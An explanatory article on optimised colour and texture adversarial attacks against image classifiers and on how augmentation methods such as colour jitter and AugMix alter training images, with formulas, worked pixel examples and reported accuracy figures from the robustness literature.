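# Colour jitter, AugMix, PixMix and other data augmentation as defences against optimised colour attacks

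## What is the difference between a random colour change and a worst-case one?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Colour can affect the label more than it should. If someone tints a red truck teal, people still see a truck, but the classifier may label it "ship". The usual remedy is data augmentation, in which engineers train the model on randomly altered copies of the training pictures and keep the original labels. The simplest version for colour is colour jitter, which randomly changes each picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

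Jitter prepares a model for accidental colour changes, such as those caused by evening sun or a cheap camera. An attacker searches the available recolourings for one that makes this particular model err. A model can do very well on accidental changes and still fail completely on those an attacker chooses.

### Loss, clean accuracy and augmentation

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about a picture x whose correct label is y. It is large when the model gives y little probability and close to zero when it gives y nearly all of it. Training adjusts θ in many small steps until the average loss over the training pictures is low. The trained model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures it labels correctly.

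Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that a model can do well on average, as measured by expected loss, and still mishandle rare but important imaging conditions, such as extreme weather. They also complain that vision researchers use "robustness" for several different things, from test accuracy to resistance against attackers.

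Augmentation adds a second average inside the first. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write it (with f for the classifier) as

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big]$$

The outer expectation runs over pictures. The inner one runs over alterations δ, which the training program draws from a known distribution r.

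### Perturbation sets

The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered version of a picture x that an attacker may produce. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a member of S(x) that the model labels wrongly although it labels x correctly. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes the set through functions instead. The adversary searches an entire set of functions g for the worst one and gives g(x) to the model. This description is more convenient for colour because a single function, such as "turn every hue by 40 degrees", works on any picture.

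Two accuracies follow. The symbol **1**{…} stands for 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong.

$$\text{average-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\min_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Only the first line needs a rule for drawing x′, so changing that rule changes its score even if the set stays the same.

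Suppose a picture has 20 allowed recolourings and the model gets exactly one of them wrong. If the recolouring is chosen at random, the model is right 19 times in 20, so its average accuracy on the picture is 95%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because the worst case is the recolouring it gets wrong. A test set made up entirely of such pictures would give the same two figures.

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed average accuracy, but a high average guarantees some worst-case accuracy if the set of possible recolourings is small. With N equally likely recolourings, a picture misclassified under any of them has an average accuracy of at most 1 − 1/N, so worst-case accuracy is at least 1 − N(1 − average). For N = 20, an average of 99.9% guarantees 98% in the worst case, while an average of 95% guarantees nothing. Hue and saturation vary continuously, so N has no limit and the guarantee disappears.

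*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes the same distinction between an expectation over corruptions and a minimum over small perturbations tailored to the classifier. Read literally, its minimum is taken outside the average over pictures, so the attacker would have to use the same perturbation on every picture. The version above lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each picture, which is harsher and is what attacks usually do in practice.

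In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tested VGG16, an older network with 93.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A single random hue shift, applied equally to every pixel in a picture, changed the label for more than 14% of the pictures. They then allowed up to 1,000 random tries per picture, with saturation changes that grew along the way, and accuracy fell to 5.7% when a picture counted as misclassified if any try caused an error. The two results are only loosely comparable because the later tries also changed saturation, so they came from a larger set of colour changes.

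Robey and colleagues use a standard between random and worst-case, counting a picture as safe if the model errs on no more than a share ρ of its perturbation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the idea for general losses, using the smallest bound that the loss stays within on all but that share. The picture with 20 recolourings passes at ρ = 0.05 and fails at ρ = 0.04. The case for this standard rests on the premise that a few rare perturbations account for much of the drawback of worst-case training. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* adds that an adversary who searches everything may be too strong and unnatural. That seems right for accidental colour changes, but the standard offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the 5% that cause errors.

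### How an attack estimates the minimum

With 20 recolourings an attacker can simply try them all. With a continuum it helps to have a direction, and the gradient supplies one. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how the loss would change if each input number went up a little. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their attack and their defence on projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at a random point in the perturbation set and repeats three steps:

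1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.
2. Move the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result has left the perturbation set, move it back to the nearest allowed point.

As a formula, with step size α and Π for the third step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Gradient descent raises the loss here because it is run on the negative of the loss. Kaufmann and colleagues apply the same loop to an attack's own settings δ, with x′ = A(x, δ), and keep δ within a bound, so the search can cover snowflakes or colours as well as individual pixels.

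Mądry and colleagues used a simpler perturbation set in their experiments. Their attacker adds a separate number to each pixel value and keeps the whole change small under an Lp norm, which makes it an Lp attack. The L-infinity norm caps the change to each value, for instance at 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few values may change a lot if the rest barely change.

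PGD finds a bad member of the set but doesn't prove that it is the worst. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A better attack can only lower it, so a respectable score may just reflect a weak attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. In the 2023 version of the work by Kaufmann and colleagues, the ImageNet accuracy of DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta, fell from 15.3% under PGD to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger bundle of attacks, with the same budget.

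Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At every step the program runs PGD against the current model and then adjusts the parameters on the pictures that PGD found:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The formula for adversarial training differs from the one for augmentation only in replacing the inner expectation with a maximum. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but 87.3% with adversarial training. Robey and colleagues state that augmentation fails to make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations, but they mention this in passing while discussing changes added to pixels, so it doesn't establish whether augmentation also fails against recolouring.

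### ImageNet-C, a measure of the average

The best-known average-case measure is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and used software to damage them in 15 ways, each at five severities. The types of damage are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

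The program that makes these pictures doesn't use a classifier. For example, it draws a separate fog cloud for each photograph and saves the result, and every model then gets the same files. The corruptions are random in the sense that nobody picked a cloud because it hides the one feature on which a given model relies. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the 15 corruptions themselves, because that would inflate the score.

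For each corruption c they add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a common reference network, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7.

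A model that gets better at clean pictures usually makes fewer errors on foggy ones too, so mCE can fall even if the model copes no better with fog itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version that counts only the errors that corruption adds. On this measure, ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. mCE is also weak evidence about recolouring, even in the average case, because the benchmark includes few colour changes. Brightness and contrast are among its 15 main corruptions, saturation appears only in an extra validation set, and hue shifts appear in neither.

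### Why a large colour change can leave the label obvious

Recolouring a pure red car pure green changes each of its pixels from (255, 0, 0) to (0, 255, 0) in RGB. Two of the three values change by 255, about 32 times the usual L-infinity limit of 8, but the object is still plainly a car.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, explain why a large recolouring can disrupt a picture less than large changes to individual pixels. An Lp attack changes each pixel separately, so large changes add visible noise. A recolouring applies one function to every pixel, turning (x₁, …, xₙ) into (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), so pixels that started with the same colour still match. Edges and shading survive, provided that f also treats similar colours similarly. Distances between red, green and blue values don't match perceived differences well, and Laidlaw and Feizi get less conspicuous results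 in CIELUV, a colour space whose distances roughly do. Hosseini and Poovendran appeal to shape bias, people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour.

People can notice a colour change and still give the picture the same label. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example by two separate conditions. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, and their average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a small tolerance. In a study with 346 participants, three colour attacks failed to produce imperceptible pictures. Only the first condition matters for a classifier's accuracy, since a visibly teal truck still has one correct label.

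The first condition also needs checking. Hosseini and Poovendran show sample images and judge the objects recognisable, and Fazlija and colleagues list that paper among those that do not evaluate image quality. In a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, human raters labelled 95.4% of clean pictures correctly and 91.2% of attacked ones, averaged over eight attacks. The lowest figure, 80.2%, was for an attack that greys the picture and shifts its colour channels in bands. None of the eight was a plain shift of hue. Some labels also depend on colour, and people would struggle to label a lemon with the hue of a lime too, so a fair perturbation set must exclude some recolourings.

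### Where a gain in the average can go

Suppose a model is tested on 100 pictures, each recoloured in 20 ways, and errs on four recolourings of every picture. Its average accuracy is 80%, but its worst-case accuracy, which counts a picture only if the model gets all 20 recolourings right, is 0%. Augmentation then raises the average to 95%. If it did so by removing three of the four errors on every picture, worst-case accuracy is still 0%. If it removed all the errors on 75 pictures and none on the other 25, worst-case accuracy is 75%. A benchmark of random recolourings gives 95% in both cases, so a higher average after training with random colour changes does not show whether the model will do better against an attacker who searches for the most harmful one.

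## How do attacks find a harmful recolouring or texture change?

An attacker first decides which recolourings to consider. A photographic negative needs no search, because every colour value x between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − x and each picture therefore has exactly one negative. Laidlaw and Feizi list it among the early colour attacks. The other attacks have settings, from two numbers for the whole picture to three for every pixel, and a program searches for settings that make the model give a wrong answer.

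The program can find values for two settings by guessing, but not for fifty thousand, so attacks with many settings rely on gradients. These attacks also tend to have tighter bounds, because an attacker who may change every pixel separately can easily ruin the picture.

### Two to four numbers for the whole picture

Hosseini and Poovendran work in HSV, a colour space with three coordinates. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation runs from grey to fully colourful, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue amounts. Their attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation:

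$$(h,\,s,\,v)\;\to\;\big((h+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\;\;\mathrm{clip}(s+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\;\;v\big)$$

The modulo wraps a hue that passes the end of the colour wheel back to the start, and the clip keeps saturation between 0 and 1. The attack leaves value unchanged on the assumption that value holds the object's structure. This is only roughly true, because changing the hue can still make a region look lighter or darker. Pure yellow and pure blue, for example, both have a value of 1, but yellow looks much lighter.

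The program makes up to N = 1,000 tries per picture. On try i, counting from zero, it draws a hue shift δ_H from the whole colour wheel and a saturation shift δ_S from between −i/N and i/N, recolours the picture and checks the model's label. It stops at the first wrong label. The first try therefore changes only the hue, and strong saturation changes are tried only after hundreds of milder ones have failed to produce a wrong label. The program needs only the label from the model.

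This procedure reduced VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.7%. Hosseini and Poovendran also tried a targeted version, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. It succeeded 35.4% of the time on pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly, so an attacker could push the average picture into about three of the nine wrong classes by changing two numbers. The attack also works on larger photographs. When Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) re-implemented it in *ColorFool*, it changed ResNet-50's predicted label on 88.9% of 3,000 ImageNet pictures.

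Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the guessing with gradients. Their attacker has four colour settings, each with its own interval:

- Hue: add an angle δ to every pixel's hue, anywhere on the wheel.
- Saturation: multiply every pixel's saturation by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3.
- Brightness: add a number between −0.2 and 0.2 to every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is up to 51 levels out of 255.
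- Contrast: multiply every colour value by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, which also makes the whole picture lighter or darker.

For each setting the program takes ten steps of PGD from a random point in the interval, moving one number instead of thousands.

When the attacker uses several changes together, their order matters, so the program also searches for the best order. It keeps a table of weights for "change j goes in position i", raises the weights that increase the loss, and picks the best complete order from the table. It tunes the changes one after another. Hsiung and colleagues also tested tuning them all at once and found it weaker. On CIFAR-10, with a rotation of up to 10 degrees as a fifth change, joint tuning fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 30.9% of the pictures the model had classified correctly, compared with 53.6% for tuning one change after another.

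Hue did most of the damage among the single colour changes. These are the accuracies of standard ResNet-50 models:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 76.1% |
| Saturation | 94.0% | 72.5% |
| Contrast | 93.7% | 71.8% |
| Brightness | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| Hue | 81.8% | 50.9% |

The comparison is uneven because the attacker can shift hue anywhere on the colour wheel but can change saturation and contrast by only 30% either way. Adding saturation to hue lowered the ImageNet figure to 45.8%. Combining all four colour changes with rotation lowered it to about 21%, but Hsiung and colleagues don't report a figure for the four colour changes without rotation.

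All of these accuracies are far above 5.7%, even though this attack uses gradients and Hosseini and Poovendran's doesn't. The wider saturation range explains some of the gap, and the networks differ. Still, the gradient search over hue looks weak. On CIFAR-10 it fooled ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the pictures the network had classified correctly, and a single random hue shift did about as much to VGG16. The step size may be part of the reason. By Hsiung and colleagues' formula, ten steps over the whole hue wheel are 45 degrees each, so the search can skip a narrow band of harmful hues.

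In one comparison, a gradient-based method did better than a grid search over four colour changes and rotation, and used far less computation. A grid with ten values for each of the five settings needs 100,000 evaluations per picture. With only one or two settings, a grid needs few evaluations, and the case for gradients is much less clear.

### Colour curves and colour maps

A shift moves every colour in the same way. With a curve the attacker can treat dark and light colours differently, for instance by raising the weak reds and lowering the strong ones. Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE) does this with one piecewise-linear curve for each of the three colour channels. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, describe it as a simple colour filter that treats the channels independently:

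$$(r,\,g,\,b)\to\big(f_1(r),\,f_2(g),\,f_3(b)\big)$$

A curve with K segments has about K free numbers, so an attacker using one curve per colour channel has roughly 3K numbers to tune by gradient descent. In a test by Yuan and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, ResNet-18 mislabelled 16.1% before the attack and 99.4% after.

With a separate curve for each colour channel, an orange and a pink that have equal red values must get the same change in red. ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, removes this limit by using a single function f that maps each whole colour to a new one. It can turn the orange slightly yellow and leave the pink unchanged.

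The program can't store f for every possible colour, so it stores it on a grid. Each picture goes through these steps:

1. Convert each pixel to CIELUV, which has one coordinate for lightness (L) and two for hue and colourfulness together (U and V), and scale all three to run from 0 to 1.
2. Lay a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points over this space and store a new colour for each point.
3. For a pixel whose colour falls between grid points, blend the new colours of the eight surrounding points according to how near they are.
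4. Run the model on the recoloured picture, compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the stored colours, and adjust them.
5. Clip any stored colour that has moved too far, and repeat from step 3.

Laidlaw and Feizi run 300 such steps with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and keep the picture from the step with the lowest loss. The attack is slightly weaker with 100 steps.

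Two constraints keep the colours plausible. The first lets each grid colour move by at most 0.06 along each scaled coordinate, which is 6 units of lightness. For U and V, which span 200 units, the scaling formula gives 12 units, but Laidlaw and Feizi write 3. They may have intended 3, because they also say that people notice changes in lightness less than changes in hue and colourfulness. Anyone reproducing the attack has to choose between 12 and 3.

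The second constraint concerns smoothness. Neighbouring grid colours should move in nearly the same direction, so that if green gets lighter, yellow-green does too. A hard limit on the difference is awkward to enforce during the search, so the program adds a penalty to the loss instead. Write c_j for a grid colour, N(j) for its neighbours, and z_i for the score that the model gives to class i before it turns scores into probabilities. The program minimises

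$$\max\!\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,\;0\Big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{k\in N(j)}\big\|\,(f(c_j)-c_j)-(f(c_k)-c_k)\,\big\|_2$$

with λ = 0.05. The first term measures the lead of the correct class y over its closest rival, and it reaches zero once the rival has caught up. After that the attack has no reason to distort the picture further, and only the penalty remains. (Laidlaw and Feizi print the two scores in the opposite order. Minimising that version would keep the label correct, so it is presumably a slip.)

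The grid is coarser in lightness than in the other two directions because, with a finer lightness grid, the attack sometimes painted the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Using only sixteen lightness levels forces nearby shades of one colour to change together.

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered a ResNet-32's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. The same attack in RGB, which could change each channel by up to about 25 out of 255, lowered accuracy to 5.9% and produced bright green blotches. An L-infinity attack of the usual size lowered it to 0.0%, so recolouring is slightly less harmful to this network than changing each pixel independently.

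ReColorAdv can fool a network just by slightly changing how light each colour is. Laidlaw and Feizi trained another network that converts every picture to greyscale first, so it can react only to lightness, and the attack still cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%.

The grid gives the attacker 16 × 32 × 32 × 3 = 49,152 numbers to set, sixteen times as many as the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The attacker has less freedom than this count suggests, because most grid colours lie too far from any colour in the picture to have an effect, and the smoothness penalty limits how independently the rest can vary. Laidlaw and Feizi also tested a version of ReColorAdv with a separate curve for each colour coordinate, much like ACE. These three curves were enough to do most of the harm. After 100 steps they left 8.4% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for the full map. In RGB the figures were 9.3%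 and 8.2%.

### One colour change per region

Shifting the hue of a whole picture often produces green skies and purple grass. ColorFool, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, avoids this by treating regions differently. It first runs a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to one of 150 kinds of region, such as sky, wall or person. It then singles out people, plants, water and sky, which would look odd to people if their colours changed much.

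The attack works in Lab, a colour space in which L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b runs from blue to yellow. Each region gets one random shift in a and one in b, and L stays the same, but people keep their colours. A full shift leaves plants between green and yellow, and water and sky between green and blue. Everything else, such as walls, cars and furniture, may take any colour. The program scales the shifts by n/N on try n out of N, so early tries are mild, and it stops when the label changes. Like the attack on hue and saturation, it uses only the model's output.

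ColorFool changed ResNet-50's label on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 91.7% of ImageNet pictures. The global hue and saturation attack changed it on 86.3% and 88.9%, respectively. Without the limits that keep plants, water, sky and people within natural colour ranges, ColorFool's ImageNet rate rose about three points to 94.8%. Shamsabadi and colleagues count any change from the model's original label as a success, even if that label was wrong, so these rates don't convert exactly into accuracies.

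NIMA is a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality. ColorFool's ImageNet pictures scored 5.24 on it, compared with 5.23 for the originals and 4.80 for pictures with a global hue and saturation shift. A good NIMA score suggests that the colours look pleasant, but it isn't evidence that a person would still recognise the object or fail to notice the change.

Natural Color Fool, by Yuan and colleagues, also starts from regions, but it uses them differently. The segmentation model finds the regions, and for each one the program picks a realistic palette from a library. The library holds 20 groups of palettes for each kind of region, all taken from real photographs. The program then mixes the chosen palettes in proportion to the regions' areas, which gives one target distribution of colours for the whole picture. Finally it recolours every pixel x with the same formula:

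$$x' = T(x-\mu)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma\,T^{\top}=\Sigma_H$$

Here μ is the picture's mean colour and Σ is the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of its three colour channels, which records how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together. The symbols with H are the same quantities for the target. The matrix T stretches and rotates the cloud of colours so that its spread matches the target's. The regions influence the choice of palette, but the recolouring depends only on a pixel's colour, so a green car and a green tree of exactly the same shade get the same new colour. The recolouring is set by only twelve numbers, nine in T and three in the new mean.

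The attack draws 50 random target distributions and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then takes 15 gradient steps on T, during which no entry may move by more than 0.2. It runs this procedure ten times and keeps the best result, for a total of 500 random draws and 150 gradient steps per picture. Yuan and colleagues run this search on a substitute model that the attacker owns, then test the finished picture on the real target model.

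cAdv, an attack by Bhattad and colleagues, hands the choice of colours to a neural network. It removes the colour from the picture and has a colourisation network paint it again, with hints about which colours belong where. Yuan and colleagues describe the search as an adjustment of the hints and their positions, while Shamsabadi and colleagues, who cite an earlier version, describe it as retraining the colourisation network for each picture. Either way the attacker needs gradients from the classifier, and the results have to look like something the colourisation network would paint.

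### Settings for every pixel, and texture

The code that Kaufmann and colleagues released with ImageNet-UA, their benchmark of optimised attacks, includes an attack called HSV. It converts the picture to HSV and runs PGD there. Unlike the hue and saturation shift, it has a separate setting for each coordinate of each pixel, which makes 150,528 settings for a 224 × 224 picture. A Gaussian filter blurs the image so that nearby pixels change together.

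The bound is much tighter than in the attacks on the whole picture. At the medium setting for ImageNet, each number may change by at most 0.03 over 50 steps. If hue runs from 0 to 1, 0.03 is about 11 degrees, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran allow the full 360. HSV can shift one patch of a red truck towards orange and the next towards pink, but it can't turn the truck teal. A model might resist either of these attacks and fail against the other.

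Texture attacks alter the fine patterns on a surface, such as fur, bark or rust. tAdv, also by Bhattad and colleagues, blends the texture of a second picture into the first and uses gradients to steer the blend towards a wrong label. advCam disguises the harmful change as a change of style, such as rust on a traffic sign. Both are meant to add a texture that a person would accept as part of the object.

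The Texture attack in the ImageNet-UA code removes texture by running an edge detector over the picture, painting the edge pixels black and turning the others towards white. The result approaches a line drawing. The attacker chooses only how strongly to whiten each non-edge pixel, again within 0.03 at the medium setting and over 80 steps. This is close to a direct test of whether a model relies more on texture than on shape.

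The benchmark's main score is based on eight core attacks, which do not include HSV or Texture. Kaufmann and colleagues use these two and nine others for tuning defences and for fuller evaluations, and their tables list accuracy by attack only for the core eight.

### Which attacks optimise and which only sample

| Attack | Numbers the attacker may choose | Search | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
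| Hue and saturation shift | 2 | Up to 1,000 random tries | The target's label |
| Composite attack, colour part | 1 to 4 | Gradient, 10 steps per setting | The target's parameters |
| ColorFool | 2 per region, none for people | Random tries | The target's label |
| Natural Color Fool | 12 | 500 random draws, then gradient steps on 9 of the 12 | A substitute model's parameters |
| ACE | About 3K for curves with K segments | Gradient | The target's parameters |
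| cAdv | Colour hints and their positions | Gradient | The target's parameters |
| ReColorAdv | 49,152 | Gradient, 300 steps | The target's parameters |
| Texture (ImageNet-UA) | 1 per pixel | Gradient, 80 steps | The target's parameters |
| HSV (ImageNet-UA) | 3 per pixel | Gradient, 50 steps | The target's parameters |
| tAdv | Pixel values, tied to the texture of a second picture | Gradient | The target's parameters |

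The hue and saturation shift and ColorFool only sample colour changes. They use the model to check whether each sample works, and a failed sample doesn't affect the next one, except through a schedule that slowly widens the range. Natural Color Fool samples first and then optimises. The other attacks follow gradients from the start.

Sampling is a serious method when there are few numbers to choose. Yuan and colleagues ran six colour attacks against ResNet-18 with each attack's default settings, and then showed the same pictures to VGG-19, which the attacks had never used. The figures are shares of pictures that each model mislabelled:

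| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-19 (not attacked) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% |
| ACE | 99.4% | 26.0% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% |

Against ResNet-18, the two samplers come within about seven points of the best gradient attack, but they are allowed much larger colour changes, so the table doesn't show which search is better within the same perturbation set. Random search does much worse than gradient search when an attack has many settings. Kaufmann and colleagues compared a random search of 1,000 tries per picture with their gradient search on the ImageNet-UA attacks, most of which have many settings. Accuracy was 74.1% under the random search and 7.2% under the gradient search.

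The VGG-19 column shows how well each attack works when the attacker can't examine the target. ACE fooled ResNet-18, the model it used for its gradients, on nearly every picture, but it fooled VGG-19 on only 26.0%, and VGG-19 already mislabelled 11.4% without any attack. Natural Color Fool did slightly worse than ACE on ResNet-18 and far better on VGG-19, probably because it makes larger colour changes. ACE and ReColorAdv make small adjustments that exploit one network's particular weaknesses, whereas a whole new palette is more likely to mislead any network that relies on colour.

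## How do colour jitter, AugMix, PixMix and style augmentation change the training images?

A network that relies less on colour should be harder to mislead with a new palette. Augmentation can reduce that reliance only if the training pictures show objects in unfamiliar colours. Colour jitter shifts hue directly, AugMix shifts it only as a side effect, and PixMix and style augmentation bring in colours from other pictures. The worked examples below all start from one pixel on the side of a red truck, with RGB values (210, 60, 60).

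### Colour jitter

In PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, part of a widely used machine-learning library, the user sets four numbers b, c, s and h. For each picture the program then draws four random factors:

$$f_b\sim U[\max(0,1-b),\,1+b],\quad f_c\sim U[\max(0,1-c),\,1+c],\quad f_s\sim U[\max(0,1-s),\,1+s],\quad f_h\sim U[-h,\,h]$$

U stands for a uniform draw, and h can be at most 0.5, which is half the colour wheel in either direction. The program applies the four changes in random order to every pixel x and clips values that leave the range from 0 to 255:

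- Brightness: replace x with f_b·x.
- Contrast: replace x with f_c·x + (1 − f_c)·m, where m is the average grey level of the whole picture.
- Saturation: replace x with f_s·x + (1 − f_s)·g, where g = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B is the pixel's own grey level.
- Hue: add f_h to the pixel's hue in HSV, as in Hosseini and Poovendran's attack.

Albumentations, another augmentation library, has an example with factors from 0.8 to 1.2 for brightness, contrast and saturation, and from −0.1 to 0.1 for hue. Suppose the program draws values at the ends of these ranges, and the picture's average grey level is 100:

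| Step | Calculation | Pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (210, 60, 60) |
| Brightness 1.2 | 1.2x; the average grey rises to 120 | (252, 72, 72) |
| Contrast 0.8 | 0.8x + 0.2 × 120 | (226, 82, 82) |
| Saturation 1.2 | 1.2x − 0.2 × 125 | (246, 73, 73) |
| Hue +0.1 | 36 degrees towards yellow | (246, 177, 73) |

The truck is now light orange. Applying the same four factors in reverse order gives (236, 167, 63), if the average grey is still 100 at the contrast step. Reversing the order therefore changes each channel by about ten levels, while the hue shift alone raised green by more than a hundred. Hsiung and colleagues' attacker searches for the most harmful order, but with settings like these most of the colour variety comes from the hue range.

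A hue range of ±0.1 covers a fifth of the colour wheel. It can turn a red truck orange or rose but not teal, while Hosseini and Poovendran's attack can use any hue. The example ranges for saturation and contrast are also narrower than the 0.7 to 1.3 that Hsiung and colleagues allow their attacker. At h = 0.5, the jitter includes every hue shift that applies to the whole picture.

"Trained with colour jitter" therefore means little without the settings. All four of PyTorch's colour jitter settings default to zero, which leaves the image unchanged. By default, Albumentations draws hue from the full colour wheel but applies the jitter to only half the images. FFCV, a fast data-loading library, has random colour operations modelled on PyTorch's but none for hue.

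PyTorch also has a stronger transform, first used to train an object detector, that randomly reorders the three colour channels in addition to the usual jitter. Reordering can turn the truck pixel into (60, 210, 60) or (60, 60, 210), so the training images may include green and blue trucks even with a narrow hue range. But there are only six possible orders, and the hues in between still depend on h.

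Colour jitter applies the same colour transformation to the whole image, so it doesn't turn a grey wall blue and a grey car yellow, as ColorFool can, or produce the patchwork of small hue changes in ImageNet-UA's HSV attack. It also leaves textures such as fur, bark and brickwork in place, so it does little to reduce a model's reliance on texture.

### AugMix: overlapping chains of operations

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, overlay several altered copies of a picture. A long series of operations soon makes a picture unrecognisable. Mixing the results of a few short series gives plenty of variety and keeps the result close to the original. Their program builds each training picture in four steps:

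1. Draw three weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 1, which makes every possible split equally likely.
2. For each weight, pick a chain of one to three random operations, each with a random strength, and apply it to the original picture.
3. Multiply the three results by their weights and add them up.
4. Draw a number m from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and blend the original back in.

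$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

Two chains are enough to show what this does to the truck pixel. The first chain solarises the picture, which means inverting every value above a threshold. With a threshold of 190, the red value of 210 becomes 45, and the pixel turns into a dark teal, (45, 60, 60). The second chain posterises, which rounds values down to a few levels. With multiples of 32 the pixel becomes (192, 32, 32). Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give

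$$0.4\,(45,60,60)+0.6\,(192,32,32)\approx(133,43,43)$$

and blending this equally with the original, at m = 0.5, gives (172, 52, 52). The teal has disappeared, and what remains is a slightly darker red. (If a chain had also moved the picture sideways, the pixel would have mixed with the colour of a neighbour.)

Such dilution is typical, because on average the original keeps half of the final weight and each chain gets a sixth. By the formula above, a single chain gets more than half of the weight in only about 17% of pictures. The mixing that keeps AugMix pictures recognisable therefore also keeps most of them close to their original colours.

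### The operations that AugMix leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, which searches for the combinations of operations that give the best accuracy on held-out pictures. To keep ImageNet-C a fair test, they removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square) because these overlap with its corruptions, and they used no noise or blur. The remaining operations are rotation, horizontal and vertical shearing, horizontal and vertical shifting, posterising, solarising, autocontrast and equalising.

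PyTorch's code for AutoAugment implements the "colour" operation as a change of saturation, and AutoAugment has no hue shift. Standard AugMix therefore does not directly change hue, saturation or brightness, and restoring the omitted operations would still not add a hue shift.

Autocontrast and equalising still change colours indirectly. Autocontrast stretches the values in each colour channel until the darkest is 0 and the brightest is 255, which can remove the orange cast of an evening photograph. Equalising spreads each channel's values evenly over the range. Both treat red, green and blue separately, so they can shift the hue, as solarising did with the truck. They also change contrast and brightness, so the augmentations overlap with ImageNet-C more than the list of omissions suggests.

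Other versions of the code use different lists of operations. The description of MosaicML's *AugMix*, written for a training library, includes contrast. An adapted copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, adds conversion to greyscale and has a longer list with colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness, but no hue shift. Two "AugMix" models may therefore have been trained on different operations, which matters when comparing them.

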